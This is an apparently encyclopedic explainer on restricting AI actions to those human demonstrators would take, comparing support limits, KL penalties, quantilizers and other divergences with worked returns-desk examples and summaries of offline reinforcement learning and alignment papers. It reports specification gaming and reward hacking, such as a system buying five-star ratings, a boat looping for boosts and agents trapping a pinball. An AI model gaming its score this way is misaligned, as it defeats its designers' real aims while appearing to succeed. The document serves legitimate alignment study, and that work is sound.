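# Restricting AI actions to those a human demonstrator would take

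## What it means to stay within what humans do

A support constraint limits an AI system to the actions a human might take in the same situation but leaves it free to choose among them. The aim is for the system to do better than the people it learned from without doing anything that none of them would try. Researchers in two fields arrived at such limits for different reasons. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward, researchers found that their systems badly misjudged actions missing from the training data. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, researchers worried that a numerical reward rarely covers everything the designers care about.

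### Policies, demonstrators and imitators

A policy is a rule for choosing actions that assigns a probability, π(a|s), to each available action a in situation s. People also have policies. For example, someone who watched a shop's returns desk for long enough could record how often the clerks take each action with each type of customer. The demonstrator is the human, or group of humans, whose actions limit what the AI may do. The demonstrator distribution, β(a|s), is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in situation s.

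Reinforcement learning papers use β for the behaviour policy, which is whatever policy produced the recorded data. This policy is often, but not always, human. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give two human examples: the treatment histories of real patients, where physicians chose the actions, and recorded conversations between customers and human operators. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, list random exploration, mixtures of tasks and logs from earlier training runs among the usual sources of the data.

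An imitator is a model trained to predict the demonstrator's actions, so it estimates β. A perfect imitator performs only as well as the demonstrator does on average, because it makes good and poor choices as often as the demonstrator does. Levine and colleagues point out that a system has to act differently from the demonstrator to do better. A support constraint lets the system change how often it takes each human action, but doesn't let it add actions the demonstrator would not take.

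Suppose a customer brings back a £30 kettle six weeks after buying it, without a receipt, and the shop wants an AI system to handle such cases. The shop judges the system by the star rating that customers leave afterwards. With invented numbers, the options might look like this:

| Action | Probability under the clerks (β) | Average star rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer store credit | 0.50 | 3.6 |
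| Exchange the kettle | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| Refuse | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Give a full cash refund | 0.049 | 4.4 |
| Give a cash refund and a £20 voucher | 0.001 | 4.8 |
| Pay the customer £50 for a five-star rating | 0 | 5.0 |

The star rating is the proxy score, the measurable objective that the system optimizes and that may differ from what its designers want. The true value of an action is how well it meets the designers' real wishes, including whatever the proxy score omits, which here would include the shop's money and its honesty. An imitator of these clerks earns about 3.4 stars on average, while a system that simply maximizes the rating pays every customer £50.

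### Support, threshold support and novel actions

The support of β in a situation is the set of actions with β(a|s) above zero, which in the table means every row but the last. A novel action is one outside the demonstrator's support in that situation, such as buying the rating. The same action can be novel in one situation and not in another. Clerks routinely give a full cash refund to a customer with a receipt on the second day, but perhaps no clerk has ever given one for goods bought at another shop.

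A limit set at exactly zero is hard to use, because over enough cases people do almost anything once, by mistake or out of malice. Practical versions therefore use the threshold support, the set of actions whose probability exceeds a small number ε. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the statistical reason that actions with very low probability rarely appear in the recorded data. With ε at 0.01, the refund with a voucher drops out of the permitted set, even though it is not a novel action. The highest-rated remaining action is the full cash refund, at 4.4 stars, nearly one star above the clerks' average.

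When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any exact action has probability zero. The definition must then use probability density, which is probability per unit of the quantity that varies, and ε becomes a threshold on density.

Once an action is in the permitted set, its probability under β no longer matters. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts distribution constraints, which make the system's probabilities match the demonstrator's, with support constraints, which restrict only which actions the system may select. The clerks give a full cash refund in about one such case in twenty, perhaps to customers with an unusually good story, but under a support constraint the system may give one every time. The star rating doesn't include what those refunds cost the shop, and a support constraint doesn't correct that omission.

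### KL divergence

The main alternative is a density constraint, which keeps the system's probabilities close to β. Closeness needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_{a}\pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

For each action, the fraction is how many times more likely the system is to take it than the demonstrator is. The formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over the actions the system takes. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A density constraint either caps this number or adds a penalty based on it.

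At the returns desk, a system that always offers store credit has a KL divergence from the clerks of log(1/0.50), or about 0.7 using natural logarithms. A system that always gives the cash refund has a divergence of log(1/0.049), or about 3.0. A support constraint with ε at 0.01 allows both. Any system that sometimes buys ratings has an infinite divergence, because the clerks never do and the ratio's denominator is therefore zero.

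KL divergence is not symmetric. If β comes first, the average is taken over the clerks' actions instead, and the divergence is infinite for any system that never does something the clerks sometimes do. Minimizing the divergence in that direction amounts to plain imitation. Han and colleagues place imitation, KL constraints and support constraints on a single scale, according to how much the demonstrator's probabilities affect the final choice. Under a support constraint, those probabilities only rule out actions outside the support.

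### What the clerks might do, what the log contains, what the imitator predicts

So far the table has given β as if it were known, but in practice nobody knows it. The demonstrator's support is also easy to confuse with two other sets that engineers can inspect.

One of these is the set of actions in the recorded data. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines the two constraints separately: a support constraint admits actions with probability above ε under the behaviour policy, while a sample constraint admits only actions that occur in the dataset for that situation. An accurate log contains only actions within the demonstrator's support, but it can omit many of them. If the demonstrator offers a refund with a voucher one time in 1,000, the chance that none of the shop's 500 records of the kettle situation shows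 one is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61 per cent. The gap is worse for continuous actions such as steering, because a driver almost never turns the wheel to exactly the same angle twice. Mao and colleagues find sample constraints too conservative when near-optimal actions are rare in the data.

The other is the set of actions to which the imitator gives probability. Because an imitator generalizes from the log, it can recover human actions missing from the log, but it can also give probability to actions no human would take. A neural network that chooses from a fixed menu usually ends in a softmax, a function that gives every option a probability above zero, so the imitator's strict support is the whole menu, including bought ratings. A threshold ε helps only if the imitator ranks the actions correctly. Suppose it gives 0.0004 to buying a rating and 0.0002 to the refund with a voucher.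 Any ε low enough to admit the refund with a voucher also admits buying a rating.

The theorems in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) concern the distribution that human demonstrations come from. The agents trained in the paper's experiments had only a sample of game recordings from that distribution, and their performance could fall short of the guarantee for that reason alone. Anyone who builds a support limit faces the same problem. The limit is supposed to allow only actions the demonstrator might take, but the engineer can only enforce a limit based on what the imitator predicts, and the imitator learns about the demonstrator only from the recorded data.

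### Value estimates are unreliable for untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, without further trials. This suits hospitals, where a half-trained system should not experiment on patients. Many of the algorithms learn a value estimate, which predicts the total reward that will follow if the system takes a given action in a given situation. They improve the estimate step by step, setting the new estimate for an action to the reward it brought plus the estimated value of the best action available next.

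The search for the best next action covers all actions, including ones absent from the data, whose estimated values are guesses. Some of these guesses are too high, and the search selects those actions. Each overestimate then feeds into the estimates for the situations that lead up to it. A system that can try actions itself soon finds the error, because it takes the overrated action and doesn't receive the expected reward, but a system limited to fixed data has no way to make this correction.

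Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much damage this does. They trained a standard algorithm on a simulated hopping robot from three kinds of fixed data. The first dataset held a million steps of deliberately varied behaviour, but the value estimates were still highly unstable. In the second case, two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one acted in the simulator to produce that data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. The third dataset came entirely from an expert. The agent trained on it soon began to take actions the expert never took, because it had overestimated their value, and it failed to learn the task.

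More data of the same kind does not fix this. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated running robot on expert data. Its value estimates were large and positive while its actual returns were negative, and adding samples did not remove the discrepancy. They restricted the policy to actions whose probability under β exceeds a threshold ε, but let it assign any probabilities among those actions. They treat the choice of ε as a tradeoff, since lowering it admits more actions, perhaps including the best one, but also more estimates that rest on little data. Work on support constraints in offline reinforcement learning largely dates from these two 2019 papers.

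### Demonstrations reflect wishes that the proxy score omits

Alignment research on this idea is a few years older. In November 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, published a post titled *New paper* announcing Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring share of some base set of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Taylor presented the paper at a workshop of the AAAI-16 conference. The post's motivating example is a system told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

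Researchers call this sort of failure specification gaming. The system scores highly on its given objective by doing something its designers did not want. In one well-known case collected by Carey, a system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. In another, simulated creatures evolved for speed grew large legs and then fell over. Current language models also game specifications. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports it across a diverse set of test environments. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate, and common countermeasures applied at the time of use did not eliminate it.

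Clerks do not buy ratings, even though the proxy score does not penalise it. Their behaviour reflects their sense of what the shop would tolerate, so limiting a system to their actions rules out some of what the shop would not tolerate.

Carey formalizes the argument by writing true value as the proxy score plus an unknown remainder, which stands for everything the designers left unstated. He assumes the demonstrators do decently on the unstated part, meaning that the remainder, averaged over their actions, is at least some number −k. An action they never take has zero weight in that average, so its remainder could be minus a billion without changing the average. Any policy that gives such an action a nonzero probability can therefore do arbitrarily badly under some set of unstated wishes consistent with the demonstrations.

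The same arithmetic limits the harm from actions humans do take, provided the remainder can only lower the score. If k is a tenth of a star, a cash refund, which humans give in 4.9 per cent of cases, can do at most about 2 stars' worth of hidden harm (0.1 divided by 0.049). A refund with a voucher, given in 0.1 per cent of cases, could do up to 100 stars' worth. The limit is therefore much looser for rare human actions than for common ones, which is another argument for a threshold above zero.

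This is a worst-case result. It shows only that demonstrations give no evidence either way about actions that nobody takes, and many of those actions would be improvements. Carey notes that designers sometimes value a system's strange solutions and can use them to find and fix errors in the reward.

The estimation problem and the omission problem often lead to the same rule, but they have different requirements for the demonstrator. For reliable value estimates, it hardly matters who produced the data or how well they behaved. Kumar and colleagues learned usable policies even from random behaviour, since random actions also reveal their consequences. But random behaviour is worthless as a guide to unstated wishes. More varied data, or a safe way to experiment, would shrink the estimation problem but not the omission problem, because a system that knew perfectly how to raise its star rating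 would buy ratings more reliably.

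## Choosing between a support limit, a KL penalty and a cap on probability ratios

A support limit, a KL penalty and a cap on probability ratios would all stop the shop's system from buying ratings, because the clerks never do it. The rules differ in how they treat the refund with a voucher, which the clerks give once in a thousand cases and customers rate above anything else the clerks offer. A support limit either lets the system give it every time or rules it out. Under a KL penalty, how often the system gives it depends on how many extra stars it brings. A ratio cap might let the system give it ten times as often as the clerks do, however many stars it brings.

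### The rules and the policies they produce

Let u(a) be the proxy score the system expects from action a. Under a support limit, the system looks for the highest average score among policies that stay inside the threshold support:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,u(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(a|s)=0\ \text{ whenever }\ \beta(a|s)\le\varepsilon$$

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the solution is always to take the permitted action with the highest score. When ε is zero, this is the strict support limit.

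Some algorithms use a softer version that spreads probability over several good actions. Han and colleagues describe one, InAC, which learns from the recorded actions. It weights each action by an exponential of its advantage (how much better it is than the policy's average) and divides that weight by the action's probability under β. The division cancels the effect of some actions appearing more often in the records, so β affects the learned policy only through its support.

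A KL penalty subtracts λ times the divergence from the average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,u(a)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\beta(a|s)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution follows from rewriting the objective as λ log Z − λ D_KL(π‖π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. So a system under a KL penalty is in effect imitating a new target, which is β with extra weight on high-scoring actions. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) makes this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a learned score for human approval.

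The weight λ determines how much more an action must score to make up for being rare under β. If one action is ten times rarer than another, it needs 2.3λ more points to end up equally likely. A cap on the KL divergence produces the same family of policies, with λ at whatever value just meets the cap. Papers on language models often write β for this weight, which can confuse readers who know β as the behaviour policy.

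A ratio cap requires π(a|s) ≤ β(a|s)/q for every action, where q is a number between 0 and 1. To get the highest average score, the system gives the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and continues until the total reaches one. This is the quantilizer:

$$\pi_q(a|s)=\begin{cases}\beta(a|s)/q & \text{if } u(a)>t\\ \text{whatever probability remains} & \text{if } u(a)=t\\ 0 & \text{if } u(a)<t\end{cases}$$

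The cutoff t is the score that separates the top q share of β from the rest. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore behaves like a demonstrator on one of the 10 per cent of occasions that the proxy score ranks highest.

The cap also limits hidden cost. Let c(a) be the amount by which the proxy score overstates the true value of action a, and suppose it is never negative. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, neither does the expected cost:

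$$\sum_a \pi_q(a|s)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a|s)\,c(a)$$

According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, relying on a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as relying on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. A cap on probability ratios is sufficient for this guarantee. It is also necessary, because if a policy exceeds the cap on even one action, the bound fails when that action causes all the harm.

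The bound is useful only if the demonstrators' own expected cost is low. Suppose half of their ordinary actions are 1,000 points better than their proxy score and half are 1,000 points worse. These errors cancel on average, but expected cost counts only the bad half, so it is 500. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is then 5,000, which is useless because no action has a cost above 1,000. Taylor found this weakness herself, and Carey's theorems cover the case where the proxy score can understate true value.

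Carey notes that a quantilizer, which caps probability ratios, imitates the demonstrator when q is 1 and takes the best-scoring action in the support as q approaches zero. A KL penalty also moves from imitation to that action as λ falls from very large to nearly zero. The strict support limit, which allows any action the demonstrator has a nonzero probability of taking, is therefore the loosest setting of either rule. A support limit offers something different from both only if it requires an action's probability under the demonstrator to exceed a threshold above zero.

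### A worked comparison

Suppose a system has four available actions, with these invented values:

| Action | Probability under β | Proxy score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | −100 |
| D | 0 | 50 | −1,000 |

A is what people usually do, and B is what they do on a good day. C is a rare abuse that scores very well and does a lot of harm. Nobody does D. The rules produce the following policies:

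| Rule | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of D | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1,000 |
| Strict support limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −100 |
| Support limit, ε = 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.097 | 0.029 | 0.874 | 0 | about −87 |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0 | about 0.52 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 |
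| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | −8.2 |
| Imitation | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.998 |

Without a limit, the system takes D for its 50 points. The strict support limit removes D, so the system always takes C, the best-scoring action left, even though people take it only once in a thousand cases. A threshold of 0.01 removes C as well, and the system takes B.

C starts out 99 times less likely than B but scores 8 points more. Under the KL penalty with λ at 1, those 8 points multiply C's likelihood relative to B by e⁸, or about 2,981, so C ends up 30 times as likely as B. With λ at 5, they multiply it by only about 5, so C stays rare. But C is still nearly six times as common as under β, and each use of it does 100 points of harm, so the added harm outweighs the gain from using B more often.

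B and C together make up exactly the top 10 per cent of β. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the probability of each by ten, so it takes C once in a hundred cases. The top 1 per cent still contains all of C, so a 0.01-quantilizer takes C one time in ten. The hidden cost of C is 110 points, because its apparent value is 10 and its true value is −100. The expected hidden cost is therefore 0.11 for the demonstrators, 1.1 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 11 for the 0.01-quantilizer. The figures for both quantilizers are the highest the bound allows.

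Of these rules, only the support limit with a threshold does better than plain imitation, whatever the values of λ and q. Under β, B is 99 times as likely as C. Ninety-nine Bs and one C are worth 98 points in total, while a hundred As are worth 100. A KL penalty and a ratio cap both move probability from A to B and C, which score higher, but neither ever makes B more likely relative to C. The threshold helps because it allows B but excludes C.

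That result depends on how often people take C. Suppose they take C in 2 per cent of cases and B in 8 per cent, and nothing else changes. C is now above the threshold of 0.01, so an AI under the support limit takes it every time and scores −100. The 0.1-quantilizer takes it a fifth of the time and averages −18.4. An AI under the KL penalty with λ at 5 averages about −9.8, and one that imitates people averages −0.94. A support limit blocks all harmful actions below the threshold but none above it, so it suits a designer who has good reason to think that every reasonably common human action is tolerable.

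### Never and hardly ever

A KL penalty excludes actions the demonstrator would never take, so a support limit isn't needed for that purpose. In the table, D has zero probability under the KL penalty at either value of λ, because the demonstrator never takes it and any policy that sometimes does has an infinite divergence. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to other measures. A ratio cap also excludes D, since 1/q times zero is zero.

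The rules differ in how they treat actions that humans rarely take. A KL penalty allows a rare action but applies a penalty that grows with the logarithm of its rarity. A support limit with a threshold forbids the rarest actions and doesn't penalize the rest.

When the demonstrators are mediocre, the main attraction of a support limit is that the system can choose freely among the actions the limit permits. Suppose people take A 95 per cent of the time and B, the better action, 5 per cent of the time, and neither does any hidden harm. With a support limit at ε = 0.01, the system takes B every time. With a 0.1-quantilizer it takes B half the time, and with a KL penalty it takes B about 12 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 6 per cent at λ = 5. Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this for offline reinforcement learning: under a density constraint, the system's performance depends on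 the overall quality of the behaviour policy. They present the support constraint as a way to avoid that dependence.

A KL penalty is also sensitive to the size of the scores. If C scored 100 points instead of 10, an agent under the KL penalty with λ at 5 would take C almost every time, because the score would multiply C's weight by e²⁰. The 0.1-quantilizer would still take C once in a hundred cases, because it uses only the order of the scores. The support limit with ε at 0.01 would still exclude C. A designer who suspects that the proxy score is wildly wrong about a few rare actions therefore has reason to be wary of using a KL penalty alone.

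### Rényi divergence

KL penalties and ratio caps belong to one family. The Rényi divergence of order α is:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_a \pi(a|s)^{\alpha}\,\beta(a|s)^{1-\alpha}$$

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, the largest ratios of π to β count for more. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so keeping it below log(1/q) is the same as keeping every ratio below 1/q.

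jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, proposed the family as a way to move between imitation and maximizing a score. The agent maximizes its score minus a weight times the divergence from a base distribution, which could be an estimate of what a human would do. A heavy weight gives imitation at any order above zero. With a lighter weight, order 1 gives the exponential formula above and infinite order gives a quantilizer.

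The order matters a good deal even among policies with the same KL divergence from β. In the first table, always taking B has a KL divergence of log(1/0.099), or about 2.3, and the 0.1-quantilizer's is also about 2.3. But a system with a KL cap of 2.3 would choose neither, because it can get a much higher score at the same divergence by taking C about 43 per cent of the time. That policy has an expected true value of about −42 and makes C some 430 times as likely as under β. Its KL divergence stays at 2.3 because the measure takes the logarithm of the probability ratios and averages over all the system's actions, including the many cases in which it still takes A.

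Intermediate orders give intermediate guarantees. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the system's expected hidden cost is at most:

$$\sqrt{e^{D_2(\pi\|\beta)}\ \sum_a\beta(a|s)\,c(a)^2}$$

This bound is weaker than the ratio cap's because it depends on the average squared cost under β, which a few very bad actions can dominate. But the system may raise some probabilities further than a ratio cap would allow.

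Orders below 1 are unsafe for this purpose, because the divergence stays finite when the system takes actions that β rules out. At order 0, the divergence depends only on how much of β's probability falls on actions that the system sometimes takes. A system that took D in 99 per cent of cases and copied the demonstrators otherwise would therefore have a divergence of zero. In a comment on jessicata's post, the user orthonormal notes that order 0 amounts to plain maximizing, and that orders between 0 and 1 lie between maximizing and the exponential formula.

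Engineers should check which family of divergences a paper uses, because different families can have similar names. *APO* (2025) trains language models with what it calls an α-divergence, which it notes is distinct from Rényi's. The *APO* family ranges between forward and reverse KL divergence.

Higher orders also have a drawback, which *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* illustrates with a Sudoku puzzle. Suppose a human and an AI can both solve the puzzle, but the AI can't work the way the human does. An imitator trained on the human's attempts then produces grids that look right but are usually wrong. A quantilizer built on that imitator will also rarely solve the puzzle, unless q is so low that the few correct grids fill the top q fraction of the imitator's outputs. At a finite order, the AI can solve the puzzle by giving the correct grid far more probability than the imitator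 does, but then little ensures that it works as a human would. The post leaves the problem open and suggests that the imitator and the human may need to do something like meet halfway.

### Total variation distance

A limit on the total variation distance between the AI's policy and the demonstrator's seems like a natural alternative. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of actions. For a single decision, it is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one policy into the other.

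This measure doesn't depend on where the probability goes. In the first table, a limit of 0.01 lets the system move one percentage point from A to D. That raises the average proxy score from about 1.1 to 1.6 and lowers the expected true value from 0.998 to about −9. Moving the same percentage point from A to B would also have reached the limit, so the system has no reason to prefer B.

Cohen and colleagues prove this in general for sequences of actions. A policy that maximizes expected score within a total variation limit takes an action more often than the base policy only if an unrestricted maximizer could have chosen that action. If the policy raised the probability of some other action, moving a little of that extra probability to an optimal action would raise the score without increasing the distance from the base policy, so the original policy would not have been the best one within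 the limit. The result holds even when the base policy copies a trusted human perfectly.

Total variation therefore works worst when the actions with the highest proxy scores are the ones to avoid, which is the situation that calls for a limit. Mao and colleagues list it with KL divergence as an example of a density constraint. A designer who reads that a system "stays close to human behaviour" needs to know which distance its developers used, because a small total variation distance still allows actions no human would take.

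### When the errors in the score have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. Extreme values are rare, but much more common than under a bell curve.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what a KL penalty achieves when the error in the proxy score has a heavy tail under the base policy. Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small.

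The construction moves a small amount of probability to very high scores. Suppose the chance that a random action scores above x is 1/x², for x of 1 or more, so that the average score is 2. If a system raised the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred, its average score would rise to about 22, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. If it instead raised the chance of scoring above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, the average would again be about 22, but the divergence would be more than 500 times smaller. The divergence keeps shrinking as the threshold rises, because the required probability falls faster than the divergence per unit of probability grows. Under a KL penalty there is then no best policy, because the sum Z in the exponential formula is infinite for every λ.

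In this construction, the system behaves like the base policy almost all the time. If true value has a light tail, its average hardly changes, and the enormous proxy score comes entirely from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though their theorem establishes only a failure to improve on the base policy. Actual catastrophe requires the further assumption that harm has a heavy tail under β. The theorem then applies to harm too, so some policies with almost no KL divergence do arbitrarily large expected harm. A ratio cap excludes those policies because it limits expected harm to 1/q times the demonstrators' average, whatever the shape of the tail, provided that average is finite.

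However, a ratio cap does not make a heavy-tailed proxy score useful. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that samples from the base policy conditional on the score exceeding a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because the highest scores go to actions with the largest errors, whose true value is no better than average. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a KL penalty as λ approaches zero.

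To see which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues tested two small reward models, the learned scoring functions used in RLHF. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model as well. The scores of the written texts looked light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. A policy that used the best one in 1 per cent of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is too little to justify the divergence.

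This is mild reassurance about two models. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The theorems that guarantee good results also assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only among mediocre actions. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre actions with large positive errors, and selecting more strongly for proxy score brings the expected true value back to the average. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that true quality fell as optimization against a reward model increased, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to this kind of dependence between error and true value.

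Clipping the score to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, and developers of game-playing systems have long done so. But where real gains and losses have heavy tails, as in trading, clipping gives large and ruinous losses the same score, so the system has no incentive to avoid the ruinous ones in particular. A threshold on the support avoids that problem because it excludes rare actions regardless of their scores. However, as the worked comparison shows, if an action with an extreme error is common enough to be permitted, the system will take it every time.

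### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Some critics of quantilizers argue that the cap offers no advantage over a much simpler rule, which lets an optimizer pick any plan it can write down in log₂(1/q) bits. They say a quantilizer performs about as well as this optimizer, so it should be about as dangerous. The limit would be 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 30 bits for q = one in a billion.

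Suppose the base distribution consists of random plans, written in a language where an n-bit plan has probability about 2⁻ⁿ. The best n-bit plan then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution by itself, so a quantilizer with q at that level does at least about as well as the n-bit optimizer. Conversely, imagine a long numbered list of samples from the base distribution, produced by a fixed pseudo-random procedure. One of the first 2ⁿ or so samples will probably fall in the top 2⁻ⁿ by score. An optimizer needs only about n bits to specify that sample's number, so it does as well as the quantilizer.

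The first half fails when the base distribution is human behaviour, because a plan can be short and still be something no human does. In the worked comparison, two bits are enough to name any of the four actions, so an optimizer with two bits of output takes D, which has a true value of −1,000. The corresponding quantilizer, with q = 1/4, never takes D. It takes A 60 per cent of the time, B 39.6 per cent and C 0.4 per cent, for an expected true value of 0.992.

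The second half still holds, because there the optimizer uses its bits only to choose among samples of human behaviour. An optimizer that picks the best of four such samples, a method known as best-of-N for language models, would also take C in about 0.4 per cent of cases. So log₂(1/q) does measure how much selection the system applies, as the objection claims, but the safety comes from selecting among samples of human behaviour. The objection regains some force if an imitator replaces β, since Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator cannot rule out simple plans in unfamiliar situations.

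If an imitator solves the Sudoku once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs about 20 bits of selection to solve it reliably, and a cap that loose allows expected hidden cost to rise a millionfold. The bits also add up over a series of decisions. Ten decisions with q at 0.1 each amount to 33 bits, so the probability of a particular sequence of ten actions can rise by a factor of ten billion. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the settings where Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. To keep the whole sequence within a factor of ten, q would have to be about 0.79 at each step, which is close to imitation. The designer therefore has to set the cap for the longest series of decisions that could together cause harm.

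## Choosing whose actions count, and finding the dangers that remain

Even if a designer knows exactly how often the demonstrators take every action, so the limit never allows a novel action by mistake, the AI can still cause harm. People sometimes do harmful things, and an AI can do damage by combining innocent human actions in new ways or repeating them far more often than a person could. How much harm the limit allows depends on who the demonstrators are and whether it applies to single words, commands or whole plans.

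### What the demonstrations guarantee

Carey calls the unstated part of true value the implicit reward, I(a), and calls demonstrations k-adequate if it averages at least −k over them. The designer doesn't know I, so Carey looks for the policy that does best in the worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{I}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,[u(a)+I(a)]\quad\text{where}\quad \sum_a\beta(a|s)\,I(a)\ge -k$$

The answer depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be:

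| Range of the implicit reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizer | Its average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Full optimization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy score − c, or the demonstrators' average proxy score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | The demonstrators' average proxy score − k |

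Taylor proved the quantilizer result for c = 0, and Carey extended it. When c = 0, a quantilizer loses k/q if all the hidden harm falls on an action that it takes 1/q times as often as the demonstrators. A system that takes an action the demonstrators never take can lose an unlimited amount.

As with the cash refund, a support-limited system that always takes an action with probability p under β can lose up to k/p. A threshold of 0.01 excludes every action with p at or below 0.01, which keeps the loss under 100 times k. A 0.01-quantilizer has essentially the same worst case, and its proxy score is at least as high, because no policy that limits each action's probability to 100 times its probability under β scores higher. On Carey's assumptions alone, a support limit therefore has no advantage over a quantilizer. A designer who prefers the support limit must also believe that rare human actions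 tend to be worse than common ones.

The guarantee fails for continuous actions. Carey points out that as the number of actions approaches a continuum, the probability of each one approaches zero, so any policy that settles on a single action can lose without bound. This includes policies that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy score and closeness to the demonstrations. A threshold on probability density doesn't help unless the designer also assumes that nearby actions are about equally harmful.

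When the implicit reward has a lower bound, either free optimization or imitation is the best choice, and a quantilizer has a worse guarantee than both. For example, when a system proposes Sudoku solutions to someone who checks them, a wrong grid wastes a minute, so the designer loses little by letting the system try anything. Restricting it to solutions a human demonstrator might propose would only prevent it from finding ones that people miss.

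If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, hidden benefits can cancel out hidden harms in the average. Suppose a hospital scores nurses on the number of patients they see per hour. In nine visits out of ten they stop to talk, which each time does 1,000 points of good that the score omits. In the tenth they hurry and miss something, which does 9,000 points of harm. The hidden effects average zero, so the demonstrations count as perfectly adequate, with k at zero. A system that makes only hurried visits stays within human behaviour but loses 9,000 points a visit. Only imitation is safe in every case of this kind, because any change in the proportion of each action could lose more hidden good than it prevents in hidden harm.

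### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy score differs from true value. He also trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy score in each task.

| Task | Human recordings | Proxy score | True value | What the maximizing agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
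| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time and distance covered in an episode | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers and kept it there |

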